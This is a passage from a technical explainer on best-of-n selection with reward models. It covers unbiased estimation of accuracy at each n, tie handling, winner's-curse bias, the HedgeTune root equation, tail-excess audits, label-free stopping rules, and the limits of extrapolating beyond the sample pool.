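| 4 | 0 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

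The estimate peaks at n = 2 and falls to zero at n = 5, where the highest-scored response is always picked. Gui and colleagues prove that V̂(n) never has more turning points than the list of rewards. But random variation can add turning points to that list, so V̂(n) may have a peak that V(n) does not.

The highest-scored response has weight n/K, which is already one half at n = K/2. Estimates for large n therefore depend on very few responses per prompt, and only more prompts can make them precise. At n = K, the estimate uses only one response per prompt, so with 500 prompts and right-or-wrong answers, its standard error can be as high as 2.2 percentage points, however large K is.

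The same weights can reduce the labelling needed. If K is 256 and only values of n from 64 upwards matter, the 20 highest-scored responses have more than 99 per cent of the weight, so the user can score all 256 and label only those 20.

### Ties and averages over prompts

When responses tie on score, the user should replace each one's reward with the average for the tied group, which gives the exact expected result of breaking ties at random. If the top two responses in the example tie, the rewards become 0, 0, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the estimates for n = 1 to 5 are 0.4, 0.55, 0.55, 0.5 and 0.5. The estimate no longer falls to zero, because that fall came entirely from the order of those two responses.

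Ties are common. In the survey of 65 pairings of reward model and task, the median pairing had at least one tie in 73 per cent of prompts. Ties seldom affected the top of the ranking, though, since one crossed the boundary of the top four in only 7 per cent of prompts.

With several prompts, the user calculates V̂(n) for each and averages the results. If every prompt has the same K, averaging the rewards across prompts at each rank first gives the same answer. To measure the uncertainty, Gui and colleagues resample whole prompts with all their responses, because responses to the same prompt share its difficulty.

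### Choosing n and judging it on the same data

Each V̂(n) is unbiased for a fixed n, but picking the n with the highest estimate is itself a best-of-n selection, so the highest estimate tends to be too high (the winner's curse).

The pool of five shows how large this bias can be. Suppose the scorer is useless, so the two correct responses are equally likely to occupy any of the ten possible pairs of ranks. Then the expected accuracy is 0.4 for every n. The highest V̂(n) is 0.4 for five of the pairs, 0.5 for one, and 1 for the four in which the top-scored response is correct, which averages 0.65. Someone who picked the n with the highest estimate and reported that estimate would therefore overstate accuracy by 25 percentage points on average. The pool in the table is one of these ten cases, so its peak could easily be due to chance.

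The usual remedy is to split the prompts in half, choose n on one half and measure the gain on the other. The halves can then swap roles, so that every label is used both to choose n and to measure the gain.

The position of a peak can also be very uncertain even when its height is not. In the controlled experiment with the Tulu reward model and the MATH-500 problems, the exact estimator put the best n at 68 when the model was given both question and answer. Smoothing the calibration curve before estimating gave values from 6 to 45, depending on the smoothing method. Accuracy was nearly flat over this range, so the choice of n hardly mattered. When the model was given only the answer, accuracy did fall at larger n, and every method put the best n at 3 or 4.

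### The root equation

Khalaf and colleagues look for the turning point with calculus. They treat n as a continuous number and differentiate the formula for V(n), writing r(u) for the calibration curve Q(u). At a turning point the derivative is zero:

∫ r(u) · (1 + n ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0, integrating from 0 to 1.

The factor 1 + n ln u is negative below rank e^(−1/n) and positive above it. As n increases, the winner comes less often from the lower ranks and more often from the higher ones. At the turning point, the expected true reward lost from the lower ranks equals the amount gained from the higher ones.

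Their algorithm, HedgeTune, converts the scores to ranks, replaces the integral with a sum over labelled responses, solves for n numerically and rounds to the nearest whole number. It needs labels only once, which they suggest could come from a strong judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use.

In the illustration, r(u) is proportional to u^12·(1−u), so true reward is highest at rank 12/13. V(n) is then proportional to n/((n+12)(n+13)). Its derivative is zero when n² = 12 × 13, which gives n ≈ 12.49, and V(12) and V(13) are equal.

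The method assumes that V(n) has only one turning point, which need not be true. For the earlier calibration curve u − u^10 + u^100, the equation becomes

1/(n+1)² − 10/(n+10)² + 100/(n+100)² = 0,

and it has two roots, at about 3.8 and 26.2. The first is the peak at n = 4. The second is the low point at n = 26, where V(n) is 0.45. A numerical search that starts between 10 and 1,000 finds the second root and so recommends the worst n in that range. Neither root is the best choice for someone who can afford 1,000 samples, because V(1,000) is 0.92. The equation itself doesn't distinguish a peak from a low point, so the user has to check V(n) on both sides.

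Replacing the integral with a sum also causes errors when n is not much smaller than the pool size. If we assign ranks of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 to the five responses in the example, the root is about 3.1, which rounds to 3, but the exact estimator peaks at 2.

For best-of-n, it is simpler to calculate V̂(n) at every n up to K and look at the whole curve. The calculus is more useful for selection rules with a continuous setting. Khalaf and colleagues give similar equations for the temperature of soft selection and for a method that draws a random number of responses from a Poisson distribution. They report that the soft version is numerically unstable.

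### Tail excess

Gui and colleagues propose using a single number, the tail excess, to detect problems among the top-ranked responses. It is the average true reward of those responses minus the average true reward of all responses. In the survey of 65 pairings, the tail excess compares the top four responses with all 32.

The result depends on how many responses count as the top. In the pool of five, the tail excess is −0.4 for the top one and +0.1 for the top two. In the survey, all six pairings with a negative tail excess for the top four also had a negative one for the top two, but for one of them, Eurus, it was slightly positive for the top eight.

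The held-out test split the prompts of each pairing into two halves and used each half in turn to set a rule for the other, giving 130 cases. If the tail excess was negative on the half used to set the rule, the rule capped n at whichever of eight values from 1 to 32 did best on that half. Otherwise it left n at 32.

They first asked whether tail excess could predict where a cap would help. In 9 of the 130 cases, the n that did best on one half gave a clear gain over n = 32 on the other half. Eight of the nine were on the Python tasks, where the earlier failures occurred. They measured the predictions by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a random case where the cap helped looks riskier than a random case where it didn't.

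| Predictor | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low tail excess | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
| Low rank accuracy | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 |

The interval for the difference between tail excess and rank accuracy runs from −0.003 to 0.042, so the test doesn't establish that tail excess predicts better. On average precision, which is better suited to rare events, tail excess scored 0.825 and rank accuracy 0.747, but the interval for that difference also includes zero. With only nine positive cases, both comparisons are weak evidence. Rank accuracy does well here because the scorers that failed on the highest-scored samples also ranked samples badly overall.

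Capping n raised accuracy by an average of 0.0085 over all 65 pairings and 0.092 over the six with a negative tail excess. Those six account for essentially all of the benefit, since gains of 0.092 on six pairings average to 0.0085 over 65. A soft selection rule based on ranks, with its strength tuned on the same half of the prompts, raised accuracy by 0.0068 overall and 0.092 on the six. The difference between the two rules is too small to distinguish from chance.

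The best n was 1 for four of the six, so in most cases the cap means not using the reward model. The experiment is good evidence that a labelled sample can identify a harmful scorer, but it provides little evidence about how well the method locates a turning point at, say, 50 samples.

A negative tail excess cannot detect every decline. If the scorer's error is independent of true reward, the top-scored responses are never worse than average, even when the error is heavy-tailed. In the earlier example with a Student-t error, accuracy falls from 40 per cent at n = 16 to 26 per cent at n = 1,000, but the tail excess stays positive because a single draw is right only 20 per cent of the time. The audit would therefore leave n at its maximum and lose most of the gain. Comparing V̂(n) at different values of n would reveal the fall.

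### Stopping without labels

Yano and colleagues propose a rule that needs no labels and works on one prompt at a time:

1. After each new response, fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far.
2. Treat the group with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the wrong ones.
3. If the lower group has the wider spread, calculate the crossover n*, where the best wrong answer is expected to catch up with the best correct one.
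4. Stop once at least 32 responses exist and their number has reached n*, then return the highest-scored response.

The minimum of 32 is there because the extreme-value approximation behind n* is unreliable for smaller samples.

They tested the rule with RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, a reward model for which accuracy fell especially often as n grew. On problems where accuracy fell, the rule was more accurate than ordinary best-of-n and used far fewer samples. It brought no improvement on problems where accuracy kept rising.

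The first result is weaker than it sounds because of the selection bias described in the last section. Any rule that stops early will look good on problems whose top-scored response happens to be wrong. The average over all problems is a fairer test, since a user can't know in advance which kind of problem they have.

Even if the scores are exactly normal and the fit is perfect, the rule can stop well past the best n. In the earlier example, half of all answers are correct, the mean scores are 1 apart and the correct answers' scores have a spread of 1. If the wrong answers' scores have a spread of 1.5, the best n is 5, with 65 per cent accuracy, but the rule can't stop before 32, where accuracy has fallen to about 56 per cent. If that spread is 1.3, the best n is 15, but the rule continues to 259.

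A bigger risk is that the high-scoring group is the wrong one. Yano and colleagues found that wrong answers had the higher average score in 11 per cent of their problems, and were ahead by at least one point in 3.5 per cent. What happens then depends on the spreads:

- If the wrong answers also have the wider spread, accuracy falls from the second sample onwards. The rule sees a lower group with a narrower spread, so it never stops early and gives no protection.
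- If the wrong answers have the narrower spread, accuracy falls at first and recovers at large n. The rule mistakes this for the opposite case and may stop before the recovery.

They argue that such cases are rare and suggest a stricter stopping condition to reduce the harm. But the earlier example of two scorers with swapped scores shows that scores alone can't rule such cases out. A small labelled sample would at least show which group is usually correct.

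The two groups may be unrelated to correctness. Some reward models give a few responses very low scores, and a mixture fit may assign these to a wide lower group. Under the rule, that fit would be a reason to stop, although best-of-n would never return any of those responses.

### Beyond the size of the pool

None of these methods can establish anything with certainty about n above K. A response that ranks first out of 256 might be in the top 0.3 per cent of everything the base policy could write, or in the top 0.001 per cent, and we can't tell which from the pool. Gui and colleagues prove that, for any K and any margin of error, the calibration curve can be changed within a small enough top share of responses that V(n) moves by less than the margin for every n up to K, but eventually returns to the average of a single draw as n grows.

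The uncertainty grows quickly with n, as the bound on hidden defects shows. Suppose K is 256 and the estimate of V(256) could be wrong by 2 percentage points. A defect that turns the top 1 in 12,700 responses from correct to wrong would fit within that error, but it would lower accuracy by 4 points at n = 512, 18 points at n = 2,560 and 87 points at n = 25,600.

More prompts reduce the error at n = 256, and so the size of the defect that could go unnoticed, but they cannot eliminate either. Using an n slightly above K is therefore a modest risk, but whether an n a hundred times larger than K is safe is a guess.

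Extrapolation can still be right. It was for the formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted, but they knew this only because they went on to measure V(n) at n = 60,000.
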